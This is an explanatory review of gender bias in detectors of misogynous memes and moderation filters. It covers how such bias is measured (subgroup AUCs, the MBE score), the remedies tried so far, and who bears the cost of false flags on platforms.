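| Text (sentence encoder) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Text (BERT) | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Picture tags | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Description of the picture | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Text and tags | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
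| Text and description | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Text and image (VisualBERT) | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

VisualBERT was the best model in cross-validation, but on the test set it correctly classified only 44% of the harmless memes. It caught 89% of the misogynous ones, slightly more than in cross-validation. No model's recall on misogynous memes fell by more than 0.01. If the test memes had been harder overall, the models should have made more mistakes on both classes.

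The lower AUCs show that the models ranked harmless memes above misogynous ones more often, which a badly chosen threshold cannot explain. Adding the same amount to every meme's score would produce more false positives, but it would not change the ranking or the AUC.

Words seem to contribute to the drop in AUC. Every model that used text lost at least 0.10, while the two that used only tags or descriptions of the picture lost 0.06 or 0.07. This fits Rizzi and colleagues' suspicion that the models had associated certain words too strongly with misogyny, although the text models also started with higher scores. Word frequencies are also consistent with this suspicion. For example, "girl" is common in both MAMI's misogynous memes and the harmless training memes that all the multimodal models misclassified.

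Rizzi and colleagues offer selection bias only as one possible reason for the errors, and the test set differs from the training set in other ways. All four types of misogyny are more common in it, and it includes only memes on which the annotators were unanimous. Neither difference explains the errors well, because the types apply only to misogynous memes, which the models still recognised, and unanimous labels should make a meme easier to classify. The harmless test memes may also differ in subject or source from those in the training set.

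The RIT Boston team took advantage of such differences in the competition. According to Fersini and colleagues, it labelled some of the test memes by hand, added them to its training data and finished third. This suggests that the official training memes did not represent the test memes well enough, though it doesn't show what was missing.

One could check this directly by comparing how often "girl", "dishwasher" and the tag "woman" occur in the harmless memes of the training and test sets. If they are much more common in the harmless test memes, the shortcuts that worked in cross-validation would produce this pattern of errors.

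### What image taggers report about women

Most detectors trained on MAMI or EXIST process the picture or the text with models that were first trained on other data. Those models may already treat women and men differently.

In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) tested Google Cloud Vision, which labels what it detects in a picture, on official portraits of members of the US Congress. The portraits are easy to compare because everyone has the same job, wears business clothes and poses in much the same way. Portraits of women received an average of 5.3 labels about physical traits, compared with 1.8 for men, and 3.0 labels about occupation, compared with 4.7 for men.

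Most of the labels were correct, but the software was biased in which correct labels it applied to women and men. It labelled more than half of the women "hairstyle" but hardly any of the men, although by the researchers' count women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair. Checking whether each label is accurate would not reveal this bias.

Microsoft's tagger returned the labels "kitchen" and "cake" for portraits of women that contained neither. A meme detector that relied on such tags could receive false evidence that an image shows a domestic scene.

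The software also overlooked women more often than men. In pictures that politicians posted on Twitter, Google's system detected 45% of the men that human coders saw but only 26% of the women. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, a 2026 paper, concerns a similar problem in newer models. Overlooking women could have the opposite effect on a meme detector, which may miss an attack on a woman if it doesn't detect her in the picture.

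These findings could help explain why "lip" and "earring" score so highly on MAMI. If the tagger reports such details more readily for women, the tags partly reflect that bias and not just what the memes show. But Balducci and colleagues used different software from the three commercial systems that Schwemmer and colleagues tested, and many MAMI memes do show women in close-up.

### What CLIP associates with women

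CLIP is a more important case because many meme detectors use its image encoder. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. If people write about women's bodies more often than men's in those captions, CLIP can learn that pattern without anyone labelling a picture.

Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, tested nine CLIP models. For each of three professions, they collected 20 pictures of women and 20 of men, excluding any sexually suggestive ones. They measured how similar each picture's embedding was to phrases such as "person to kiss" and subtracted its similarity to words for the profession, such as "scientist". They then took the difference between the averages for women and men and divided it by the standard deviation across all the pictures.

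The women's pictures were significantly closer to the sexual phrases in eight of the nine models for business, in seven for medicine and in three for science. The largest effect was 1.20 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. One of the nine models was trained on a different collection of web pictures and showed the effect for all three professions, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI's data.

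A large effect in standard deviations can still be a small difference in similarity. The result means that CLIP places a woman's picture closer to "person to kiss", relative to "scientist", than it places a man's. It could still choose "scientist" for a woman in a laboratory.

In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues used photographs of ten women, each showing the same emotions in a black shirt and in a black bra. Captions from a program based on CLIP included words for the women's emotions less than half as often when they wore the bra. The experiment shows an effect of clothing, but it included no men, so it can't show whether their captions would change in the same way. A meme detector that relies on such captions could miss that a woman looks frightened or angry.

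### "Racy" pictures

Filters that score pictures for sexual content are a closer comparison to meme detectors, since both are used to flag content. Two journalists tested commercial filters on hundreds of photographs for The Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023). Microsoft's filter scored a picture of two women in underwear 96% for "raciness" and a picture of two men in underwear 14%.

One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then photographed himself. Bare-chested in long trousers, he scored below 22%. His score rose to 97% when he wore a bra and 99% when he held it beside him. The filter reacted to an object associated with women even with no woman in the picture, much as a meme detector might react to a dishwasher. Mauro changed little except the bra, so his test is better evidence of a cause than any comparison of word frequencies, but it covers only one person and one filter.

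Microsoft replied that its initial results did not suggest a disproportionately high rate of false positives for women. The journalists' examples can't show whether that is right, because the journalists chose the photographs themselves and didn't report error rates. More systematic research on filters in general supports the journalists. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three widely used filters and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found the same for two of the three filters it tested on artworks.

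Zawadzka and Głomb (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, asked newer vision-language models to make moderation decisions and give reasons for them. The direction of gender bias varied between models, and two were stricter with pictures of men. A large model used to detect misogynous memes will therefore not necessarily be harsher on pictures of women.

### Does the bias reach meme detectors?

None of these studies of taggers, CLIP and filters tested a detector of misogynous memes, but the biases they found could plausibly carry over to one. Nudity is strongly tied to the misogynous label in MAMI, so a detector that uses CLIP may learn to give higher scores to embeddings that resemble sexual content. CLIP places pictures of professional women slightly closer to sexual phrases than it places pictures of men. A harmless meme about a female executive could therefore get a higher score than the same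 meme about a man. There is evidence for each step separately, but not for the whole chain.

In an example from Rizzi and colleagues, a general captioning model described a misogynous meme as showing "a woman in a tank top", and the classifier correctly flagged the meme from that description alone. The description contains nothing misogynous, and a harmless photograph with the same description would have received the same score.

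However, that classifier didn't flag too many memes overall. On the test set, it let through 65% of the harmless memes and caught only 48% of the misogynous ones. Using a general model's description of a woman therefore doesn't by itself push a detector towards "misogynous", because the training labels determine how the detector uses that description.

When chat models classify memes without training on MAMI's labels, any bias they have must come from their earlier training or the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash made nearly balanced errors on MAMI's memes, which suggests that what it had learned about women elsewhere did not make it flag too many harmless memes. This evidence is weak because trained classifiers also made fairly balanced errors outside the official test set.

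## How is this bias measured, and do the remedies work?

An ordinary test set can hide a detector's reliance on a word like "dishwasher". If most of the dishwasher memes in the set are misogynous, a detector that reacts to the word alone will still get most of them right. Researchers therefore build test sets, initially of tweets, in which such a word is as common in harmless examples as in misogynous ones.

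### Template sentences

In *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019) worried that a classifier might give "You are a woman" a high misogyny score only because misogynous tweets often contain the word "woman". They took twelve words for women from a thesaurus and put each one into the same sentence patterns, such as "[word] should be protected" and "[word] should be killed", so the word itself carries no information about the label. This produced 1,464 sentences, 122 per word, half of them misogynous.

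The classifier had an AUC of 0.717 on real tweets and 0.634 on the template sentences. Some of that gap may not be due to bias, because template sentences like "appreciate women" don't look much like tweets.

To reduce the bias, the researchers added tweets from another collection until tweets containing each word were no more likely to be labelled misogynous than tweets in the dataset overall. They also trained a control version with the same number of randomly chosen extra tweets. The table shows the versions in which the added tweets also matched the originals in length. The last column measures how much the false positive rate varies between the twelve words.

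| Training data | AUC, real tweets | AUC, templates | Variation in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 0.717 | 0.634 | 17.5 |
| With balancing tweets | 0.700 | 0.644 | 8.8 |
| With random tweets | 0.714 | 0.638 | 12.2 |

Balancing halved the variation, but adding random tweets produced about 60% of that reduction, so much of the benefit came from having more data. The balanced classifiers also missed more misogynous sentences, probably because all the balancing tweets were harmless.

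A year later the same problem became part of a shared task on Italian tweets, described in *AMI @ EVALITA2020* (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2020). In one sub-task, half of each system's score came from 1,908 template sentences with words such as "moglie" (wife) and "fidanzata" (girlfriend). Jigsaw, a team from Google, won with 0.882, against 0.602 for the organisers' baseline. It had trained its model further on Wikipedia sentences that contained some of these words, all labelled not misogynous.

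This remedy takes little effort, but Jigsaw knew which words the test would use, and a platform would have to guess them. Errors also occurred with words for people who are rarely targets of abuse. About 39% of the predictions for sentences about grandmothers were wrong, including some for "nonne belle" ("lovely grandmothers").

### Three AUCs for one word

Both projects used three AUCs that researchers had developed for toxic comments. An invented example with eight memes shows how they work. Each number is a detector's estimated probability that a meme is misogynous.

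| | Misogynous memes | Harmless memes |
|---|---|---|
| With "dishwasher" | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.60 |
| Without "dishwasher" | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.20 |

The *subgroup AUC* uses only the memes that contain the word. Both misogynous dishwasher memes score higher than both harmless ones, so this AUC is 1.00.

The second AUC, called "background positive, subgroup negative" (BPSN), compares misogynous memes without the word to harmless memes with it. The misogynous meme has the higher probability in only one of the four pairs (0.65 against 0.60), so the BPSN AUC is 0.25. A low value means the word raises the probabilities of harmless memes above those of misogynous memes without it.

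The third AUC, "background negative, subgroup positive" or BNSP, compares misogynous memes that contain the word with harmless memes that don't. Here it is 1.00. It would be low if the word made the detector miss misogynous memes, as the word "cat" might.

The ordinary AUC for all eight memes is 0.81, which seems good. Only the BPSN AUC shows that the detector gives every dishwasher meme too high a probability. Averaging the three AUCs hides this bias again. The average is 0.75, and it would be the same for a detector with the opposite bias (a BPSN AUC of 1.00 and a BNSP AUC of 0.25).

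### The 140-meme challenge set

Rizzi and colleagues adapted this method to memes. They took the words and picture tags with the most extreme bias scores in MAMI's training data and assembled 140 memes that contain them, half misogynous and half harmless. They call the set synthetic, but it includes memes from the web as well as ones they made.

The set contains memes with few other elements that could offset or reinforce the effect of the suspicious one. A harmless meme with "dishwasher" could not contain any element associated with harmless memes, such as a cat, because it might cancel out the word's effect. A misogynous meme with "dishwasher" could not contain any other element associated with misogyny. The rules are reversed for words associated with harmless memes. One harmless meme in the set jokes about using a dishwasher wrongly and shows a woman, so it has three elements associated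 with misogyny: the word, the dishwasher in the picture and the woman.

The researchers then calculate the three AUCs for each element and average them, giving words and picture tags equal weight. Their final score, Multimodal Bias Estimation (MBE), is

MBE = ½ × AUC on ordinary memes + ½ × AUC on challenge memes,

where the ordinary memes are the official MAMI test set. A higher score is better.

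The printed formula for the challenge AUC mistakenly adds the three AUCs without dividing by three, so random guessing would score 1.5 and a perfect detector 3. All the reported values are below 1, so the researchers must have divided by three. The formula for the 2020 shared task also leaves out the division, so a perfect system would score 2.

| Model uses | AUC, ordinary memes | AUC, challenge memes | MBE |
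|---|---|---|---|
| Text and picture tags | 0.786 | 0.657 | 0.721 |
| Text and description of the picture | 0.757 | 0.762 | 0.760 |
| Text and image (VisualBERT) | 0.773 | 0.617 | 0.695 |

VisualBERT ranks 77% of pairs correctly on ordinary memes but only 62% on the challenge set, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that it relies on some of the listed elements, or on things that accompany them. It is weaker evidence that VisualBERT flags too many harmless memes, because Rizzi and colleagues report only the average of the three AUCs. The low score could also come from VisualBERT missing misogynous memes because they mention McDonald's.

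The model that uses descriptions shows no drop, and the researchers conclude that it is less biased. However, they selected the challenge memes by words and tags, which are the inputs of the text-and-tags model, and did not look for suspicious words in the descriptions. If the model that uses descriptions has learned to react to "a woman in a tank top", this test may not reveal it.

The set is also very small. The published percentages for individual words are all multiples of one seventh, which implies seven misogynous and seven harmless memes for each of ten words. With so few memes, a subgroup AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of almost ±0.3. Averages over all the elements are more reliable than the results for single words, which are very weak evidence.

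### Tuning for the combined score

The first remedy that Rizzi and colleagues tried leaves the training memes unchanged. Before training a neural network, developers choose settings such as the number of artificial neurons and the size of each adjustment, and they usually pick the ones that give the best ordinary score. The researchers instead looked for the settings with the highest MBE.

The detector's settings were chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which takes fewer attempts than trying every combination. It first trains a detector with some initial settings and calculates its MBE. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the MBE of untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It tries the settings with the largest expected improvement, updates the statistical model with the result, and repeats.

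The MBE of the text-and-description model rose from 0.760 to 0.786. Its AUC increased on both ordinary memes (0.757 to 0.780) and challenge memes (0.762 to 0.793). The text-and-tags model's MBE rose more, from 0.721 to 0.763, but only the text-and-description model's gain was statistically significant. VisualBERT's score didn't change because the search ended with the settings it already had.

It is unclear how much of this is a reduction in bias. The original models had fixed settings, so almost any careful tuning might have improved them, and the AUC on ordinary memes did rise by more than 0.02 in both cases. Rizzi and colleagues don't report a fair control, which would tune the same models for AUC on ordinary memes alone, much as Nozza and colleagues compared balancing tweets with random ones.

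The researchers also used the challenge memes for tuning. In each of ten rounds, they chose the settings using nine tenths of the memes and tested on the rest. No model was therefore tested on memes used to tune it, but the test memes contained the same ten words and followed the same selection rules, so the results can't show whether tuning would help with other words.

The changes for individual memes are less encouraging than the averages. The researchers report that tuning moved the text-and-description model's probability towards the correct label for 86 of the 140 challenge memes (61%). Of those 86, only 36 moved by more than 0.1. The next table converts the published percentages for each word into counts.

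| Challenge memes | Moved towards the correct label |
|---|---|
| Harmless, with a word associated with misogyny | 14 of 35 |
| Misogynous, with a word associated with misogyny | 27 of 35 |
| Harmless, with a word associated with harmless memes | 27 of 35 |
| Misogynous, with a word associated with harmless memes | 18 of 35 |

The first row contains the memes that most need correction, such as the joke about using a dishwasher wrongly. Tuning did no better than chance on them. For "dishwasher", the predicted probabilities moved in the right direction for all seven misogynous memes but only two of the seven harmless ones. Overall, the tuned model seems to follow the associations of these words at least as much as before. Its AUC for "dishwasher" still rose from 0.74 to 0.78, which is possible because AUC depends on how the model ranks the memes, not on the actual probabilities.

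For the picture tag "woman", which is far more common than any of these words, tuning raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.70 in the text-and-description model but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.61 in the text-and-tags model.

### Changing the mix of training memes

Rizzi and colleagues compared tuning with two existing methods that select which memes to train on. The first, REPAIR, weights each training meme based on how much it adds to a reference model's penalty, then uses the weights to resample the collection. This is meant to stop easy examples, which a model can solve with a shortcut, from dominating. They tried five ways of using the weights. The second method, which they call "narrow topic", is a sampling technique from research on abusive text.

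The table shows the results for the text-and-description model.

| Version | AUC, ordinary memes | AUC, challenge memes | MBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.757 | 0.762 | 0.760 |
| Tuned for MBE | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.786 |
| REPAIR, best of five | 0.754 | 0.727 | 0.740 |
| REPAIR, worst of five | 0.316 | 0.325 | 0.321 |
| Narrow topic | 0.739 | 0.818 | 0.778 |

Every version of REPAIR made the model worse. The researchers suggest that the values they copied from the original method left too little for the model to learn from. That doesn't fully explain the worst result, an AUC of 0.32, which means the model usually ranked memes in the wrong order. A model that had learned nothing would have an AUC of about 0.5. Perhaps the memes that remained mostly contradicted the usual patterns, so the model learned those patterns in reverse.

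Narrow-topic sampling is an exception to these poor results. It reached a higher challenge AUC than tuning did, but lost 0.018 on ordinary memes. It also raised the challenge AUC of the text-and-tags model from 0.657 to 0.790, a much larger gain than tuning's. Tuning scores higher on MBE only because MBE gives ordinary memes half the weight. Someone who cared mainly about the suspicious words would prefer narrow-topic sampling. But with VisualBERT, it reduced the ordinary AUC to 0.467, which is worse than guessing.

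### Masking suspicious words

Another approach is to hide the suspicious words during training. Balducci, Rizzi and Fersini (2023), in *Bias Mitigation in Misogynous Meme Recognition*, tested this on an ensemble of simple classifiers, some using the text and others the objects detected in the picture. The ensemble combines their probabilities, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers.

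In training memes labelled misogynous, the method replaces words associated with misogyny, such as "dishwasher", with a placeholder. It uses a different placeholder for words associated with the harmless label in memes that have that label. For objects in pictures, it sets the object's detected probability to zero and adds a number that records the masking.

The choice of what to mask depends on the label, so "dishwasher" is masked in the misogynous training memes but left in the harmless ones. A classifier trained on these memes sees the word only in harmless ones, so masking turns the word into evidence of harmlessness instead of making it neutral. The placeholder also predicts the label perfectly during training, but it can't do so for a new meme, because masking requires a label that isn't known yet.

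The 2023 paper says that masking also applies at prediction time but doesn't explain how. If the researchers had masked the test memes according to their true labels, the placeholders would have revealed those labels. The longer 2025 paper by Balducci and colleagues describes masking only as a change to training, which avoids this problem.

Replacing a word in every training meme, whatever the meme's label, would be simpler and would actually remove the word, but neither paper tests this. Both versions would leave synonyms untouched. Rizzi and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same weakness. If it identifies one insulting word for a sex worker as biased, it does nothing about "prostitute" or "escort".

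### Correcting probabilities at prediction time

In 2025 Balducci and colleagues added two remedies that don't require retraining. The simpler one applies when a meme contains an element associated with misogyny. It multiplies the ensemble's probability of "misogynous" by the ensemble's MBE on memes with such elements, which is below 1, and leaves the probability of "harmless" unchanged. A more biased ensemble therefore gets a larger correction.

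Suppose the factor is 0.8 and the ensemble gives a dishwasher meme a probability of 0.53 for "misogynous" and 0.47 for "harmless". The correction reduces 0.53 to 0.42, so the ensemble now labels the meme harmless. More generally, if p is the original probability for "misogynous", the ensemble applies that label only if 0.8p is greater than 1 − p, so p must exceed about 0.56. The correction therefore amounts to a higher threshold for memes that contain a listed element.

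A higher threshold reduces false positives, but it can't help the ensemble distinguish a harmless dishwasher meme from a misogynous one. Every dishwasher meme has its score scaled by the same factor, so their order stays the same and so does the subgroup AUC. The BPSN AUC improves because harmless dishwasher memes rank lower, and the BNSP AUC gets worse because misogynous ones rank lower too.

The second remedy calculates a separate factor for each classifier and each element. It can change the order of the dishwasher memes, because classifiers that handle the word badly lose more of their influence.

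| Version of the ensemble | AUC, ordinary memes | AUC, challenge memes | MBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.779 | 0.799 | 0.789 |
| Masking in training | 0.765 | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| One factor for all elements | 0.773 | 0.815 | 0.794 |
| Separate factors | 0.772 | 0.810 | 0.791 |

All three remedies raised AUC by between 0.01 and 0.02 on the challenge memes but lowered it by up to 0.015 on ordinary ones, so the MBE rose by at most 0.005. The gains also depended on the input. Masking raised the challenge AUC from 0.761 to 0.792 when the classifier used only text, with almost no loss on ordinary memes, but both prediction-time corrections lowered the challenge AUC when it used only pictures.

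Such results can change substantially when an experiment is repeated. In the 2023 paper, masking raised the challenge AUC from 0.791 to 0.831, and the improvement in MBE was statistically significant. In 2025, the same method raised the AUC on the same challenge set from 0.799 to 0.819, half the earlier gain.

Balducci and colleagues also found that their ensemble beat a fine-tuned CLIP model on both ordinary memes (0.779 against 0.621) and challenge memes (0.799 against 0.684). Other detectors built on CLIP have done well on MAMI, so this one was probably poorly trained, and the comparison is weak evidence about whether modern models are more biased than simple ones.

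None of these experiments on memes reports the share of harmless memes that a detector still flags after the remedy, which would be the most useful number. Rizzi and colleagues' original models flagged about half of the harmless memes in MAMI's test set, and a better AUC doesn't show that this share fell.

### Neutral twins

More recent work tries to make the training memes less misleading. In *Labels or Input?*, Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025) automated counterfactual augmentation, which pairs a hateful meme with a harmless one that has a similar picture. Facebook's researchers had done this pairing by hand.

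One research team used Facebook's Hateful Memes collection, which covers many target groups. One model described each picture, and a language model used the description and the caption to pick out memes in which only the caption was hateful. Other models then wrote a neutral caption to suit the picture and generated a new meme from the description and the new caption. This produced 2,479 harmless counterparts to the hateful memes. A model trained on both versions should learn that the picture alone doesn't determine the label.

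The benefits were modest. The F1 score of the best model, Qwen2-VL, rose from 69.6 to 71.3 out of 100, with a margin of error of about 1.8 on each score. The text model RoBERTa gained 5.4 points of F1 but lost 1.8 points of accuracy, and one image model got slightly worse.

These scores don't show whether the models rely less on misleading cues. Singh and colleagues measured accuracy and F1 on ordinary test memes, not false positives on harmless memes about particular groups. The training set with twins was also 16% larger, and the researchers did not test the effect of adding the same number of unrelated memes.

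The twins could introduce a new shortcut. Because they are all harmless and computer-generated, a model could learn to recognise generated pictures instead of learning to ignore the subject. The researchers found that seven of the 200 twins they checked had no caption, and in one example the new picture no longer showed that the person had a disability.

### Testing the model directly

Researchers can also test what a trained model relies on by removing something and checking how the output changes. *Seeing Through VisualBERT* (2024) cancels the model's internal signal for one concept and measures how much the predicted probability changes. If the probability of "hateful" falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the concept's effect on the prediction for that meme is 0.3. This method measures the detector itself, unlike the bias score for words and tags.

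Examining a model's mistakes gives less formal evidence of bias. *SAFE-MEME* (2024) reports that T5-large, a text-only model, classified harmless memes as hateful when they mentioned a group that is often targeted. Nozza and colleagues had looked for the same kind of error in tweets five years earlier.

Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) report the largest controlled test so far in *FBHM*. They designed 500 memes around 25 techniques, such as sarcasm, disguised spelling and replies to hate speech. They made ten versions of each meme, which differ only in the group they are about. The ten groups include women and men.

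| Model | Macro-F1 on MAMI | Macro-F1 on FBHM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, without extra training | 78.6 | 46.0 |
| Qwen-3, trained on MAMI | 80.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.8 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.8 | 50.2 |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the models depend on shortcuts, such as associations with particular groups, but the sharp drop in performance has other possible causes. The new memes are deliberately difficult, and some refer to a racial group only through colour codes or algebra. Only one version in ten is about women, so training on MAMI doesn't prepare a detector for most of the targets. Qwen-3 did just as badly without being trained on MAMI, so MAMI's biases can't be the main reason for its low score.

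Comparing a model's predictions for the different versions of each meme would test bias better than the paper's comparison of macro-F1 between groups. If a model flags a harmless joke about women but not the same joke about men, only the group can explain the difference. Macro-F1 can be equal for women and men even if the model flags too many harmless memes about one group and misses too many hateful ones about the other.

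All the models the researchers examined for errors, including GPT-5-mini, tended to wrongly flag memes that argue against hatred, because these memes combine hostile words with the name of a group. Distorted lettering caused even more false alarms, because the models could no longer read the friendly part of the text but still recognised the group's name. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and larger current models may handle both cases better.

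### Steering a model with 500 memes

Bhaskar and colleagues also propose a remedy. Their method leaves the model itself unchanged but adds a fixed correction to the list of numbers that each layer produces:

new list = old list + c × α × v,

where v is a learned list of the same length, α is a learned weight for that layer, and c sets the overall strength. The corrections for the whole model contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with the billions in the model itself. The researchers learned them from 500 labelled memes, which were ten versions each of 50 designs, and tested them on the other 450 designs.

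With these corrections, the score of the Qwen-3 version trained on MAMI rose from 46.8 to 75.4 on the new memes and fell slightly on MAMI, from 80.2 to 78.9. Fine-tuning on the same 500 memes had no effect (46.7), and putting 32 labelled examples in the prompt helped only a little (49.6).

This improvement is far larger than any from the earlier remedies, but it doesn't yet show that the model is less biased. The same four researchers made all the memes using the same 25 techniques, so the corrections may partly teach the model patterns specific to this collection. The method also worked less well on InternVL-3.5, another open model, which gained less than six points without earlier training on memes and lost more than six on MAMI. Developers can't apply it to models like GPT-5-mini, because it requires access to a model's internal values. Even in Qwen-3, it only partly reduced the false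 alarms on memes that argue against hatred.

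## Who bears the errors when a detector is used for moderation?

Half of MAMI's test memes are misogynous, but the share on a platform is far smaller, so a larger proportion of a detector's flags will be wrong there.

### From the test set to a platform

Let π be the prevalence, meaning the share of memes that are misogynous. Let R be the detector's recall and F its false positive rate, the share of harmless memes that it flags. Precision is then

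precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The fraction is the share of all memes that are both misogynous and flagged, divided by the share that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly.

The 2023 classifier by Rizzi and colleagues that uses text and picture tags has a recall of 0.86 and a false positive rate of 0.43. Half the memes in the test set are misogynous, which gives the classifier a precision of 67%. If only 1% of a platform's memes were misogynous, its precision would fall to about 2%. Out of a million memes, it would catch 8,600 of the 10,000 misogynous ones and flag about 426,000 that are not misogynous.

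A flag multiplies the odds that a meme is misogynous by R/F, which is 2 for this classifier. If the odds are 1 to 99 before the flag, they are 2 to 99 after it, so the flagged meme is still almost certainly not misogynous.

Newer systems do much better. On Chinese memes from the CC-MMD challenge, Hossain's 2026 system caught 44 of 47 misogynous memes and flagged 5 of 123 harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a meme is misogynous by about 23. The table shows the same calculation for that system and for a classifier of Brazilian comments from *MISO-BR*.

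| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision when tested | Precision at 5% prevalence | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizzi and colleagues, English memes | 0.86 | 0.43 | 67% | 10% | 2% |
| *MISO-BR*, Portuguese text | 0.82 | 0.16 | 84% | 22% | 5% |
| Hossain, Chinese memes | 0.94 | 0.04 | 90% | 55% | 19% |
| Hossain, Malayalam memes | 0.84 | 0.08 | 87% | 35% | 9% |
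| Hossain, Tamil memes | 0.73 | 0.14 | 65% | 22% | 5% |

At a prevalence of 1%, four out of five memes flagged by even the best detector in the table would be flagged wrongly. That estimate is uncertain, because five errors in 123 memes are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 2% to 9%, which would put precision anywhere from 35% down to 9%. The detector's figures are also probably too good, because Hossain used the same memes to decide which version of the model to keep. On the official test memes, macro-F1 was 0.90 for Chinese and 0.52 for Tamil, compared with 0.94 and 0.79 on the memes in the table.

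The true prevalence of misogynous memes is unknown. *MISO-BR* calls 5% a generous estimate for misogyny in replies to a public figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts adult nudity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11% and violent or graphic content on Facebook at 0.15–0.16%. These figures cover other kinds of content and only what remains after Meta's removals, but they suggest that a prevalence of 1% for misogynous memes is not unrealistically low. At 1%, a detector with a recall of 0.86 would have to flag no more than about one in 1,000 harmless memes for nine in ten of its flags to be correct.

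### Why the average hides the problem

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. MAMI's organisers searched for memes about women, so the harmless memes in the test set are harder to classify than the average harmless meme on a platform. Platforms also carry memes about football, exams and cats, and most detectors would flag few of those.

Suppose that 5% of a platform's harmless memes resemble MAMI's, and that Rizzi and colleagues' classifier flags 43% of those but only 1% of the other harmless memes. Its overall false positive rate is then 3.1%. If 1% of all memes on the platform are misogynous, its precision is 22%, compared with 2% if it flagged 43% of all harmless memes.

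About 70% of the wrong flags would fall on the 5% of memes that are harmless and about women. People who post these memes would have 43% of them flagged, while the platform could truthfully report an error rate of 3% for all posts. An overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of how a detector affects the people most exposed to its mistakes.

### Women who post pictures of themselves

No published study appears to have measured how often a misogynous-meme detector flags women's own pictures. The closest evidence concerns filters for nudity and "racy" images.

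During The Guardian's investigation of such filters, the journalist Gianluca Mauro noticed that a LinkedIn post with a picture of two women in tube tops got 29 views in an hour, while the same text with another picture got 849. In a second test, a photograph of two women in underwear got 8 views in an hour and one of two men in underwear got 655. Each of these large differences comes from a single pair of posts, and the number of views also depends on who is online and how the first readers react. Nobody outside LinkedIn could see whether a filter had limited the posts.

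Moderation errors can do considerable harm to someone who depends on a platform for work. Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of childbirth and breastfeeding, told The Guardian that Instagram had removed some of her pictures and kept others out of the section where new customers might find them. She feared losing her account, so she began covering nipples in her photographs, although she considered this offensive to women. A count of removed posts would not include this self-censorship.

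A larger study, *The Rule of Law on Instagram* (Witt, Suzor and Huggins, 2019), examined 4,944 images of underweight, mid-range and overweight women and found that often one image stayed up while a similar one disappeared. Up to 22% of the images had disappeared although they didn't seem to break any rule. The researchers couldn't tell whether Instagram or the users themselves had deleted them, so 22% is an upper limit on wrongful removals.

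AlgorithmWatch's *Undress or fail* reports that Instagram favoured photographs of scantily clad women and men. It describes a food entrepreneur who felt that her posts reached few followers unless she wore swimwear. A ranking system can promote such pictures while a filter removes some of them, so it's hard to predict how adding a misogyny detector would affect a particular woman's reach.

### People who quote abuse to condemn it

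The evidence on counter-speech is stronger, though it comes from text. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examined human experts' replies to hateful statements. The replies often repeated some of the hateful wording. ToxiGen, a hate speech classifier, labelled 24% of them hateful. The toxicity score of Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, misclassified 20%, and GPT-4 misclassified 9%. The margins of error are between 5 and 10 percentage points. Prompts that explained the difference between using words and quoting them reduced the errors.

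Those models are old, but Bhaskar and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-5-mini.

Dutta and Banducci (2025), in *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, tested whether five small open models could label tweets about women in the UK Parliament as sexist, anti-sexist or neither. The best result was a macro-F1 of 0.54, and the researchers conclude that the models found too much sexism and often failed to recognise opposition to it. The first conclusion is less certain because, where three annotators had voted on a tweet, the researchers kept the label with the fewest votes to preserve minority views. A tweet that two of the three considered sexist could therefore count as "neither", and a model that called it sexist would be marked wrong.

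An audit of AutoMod, the moderation tool on the streaming site Twitch, found both kinds of error. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments to private channels and recorded which ones AutoMod blocked. The misogyny filter caught 19% of the misogynous comments overall, and only 4% of those from a collection of hate without explicit insults. The researchers also had a chat model write harmless educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a medium setting, although Twitch's rules allow such uses.

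The 89.5% applies to sentences that the researchers designed to be difficult, not to ordinary chat. Another of their tests explains the pattern. When they replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, it caught every one. A tool that depends so heavily on slurs will block a woman who repeats an insult to object to it, and will miss a man's politely worded insults against her.

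*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, reports that the services flagged counter-speech and reclaimed insults but missed hatred expressed in coded language.

### Women targeted by memes that pass

When a detector misses a misogynous meme, the women the meme targets must put up with it or report it themselves. When Chowdhury and colleagues tested vision-language models, one open model caught only about a third of the hateful memes, mainly because it missed implied hatred. The memes in that test concerned many groups, not just women.

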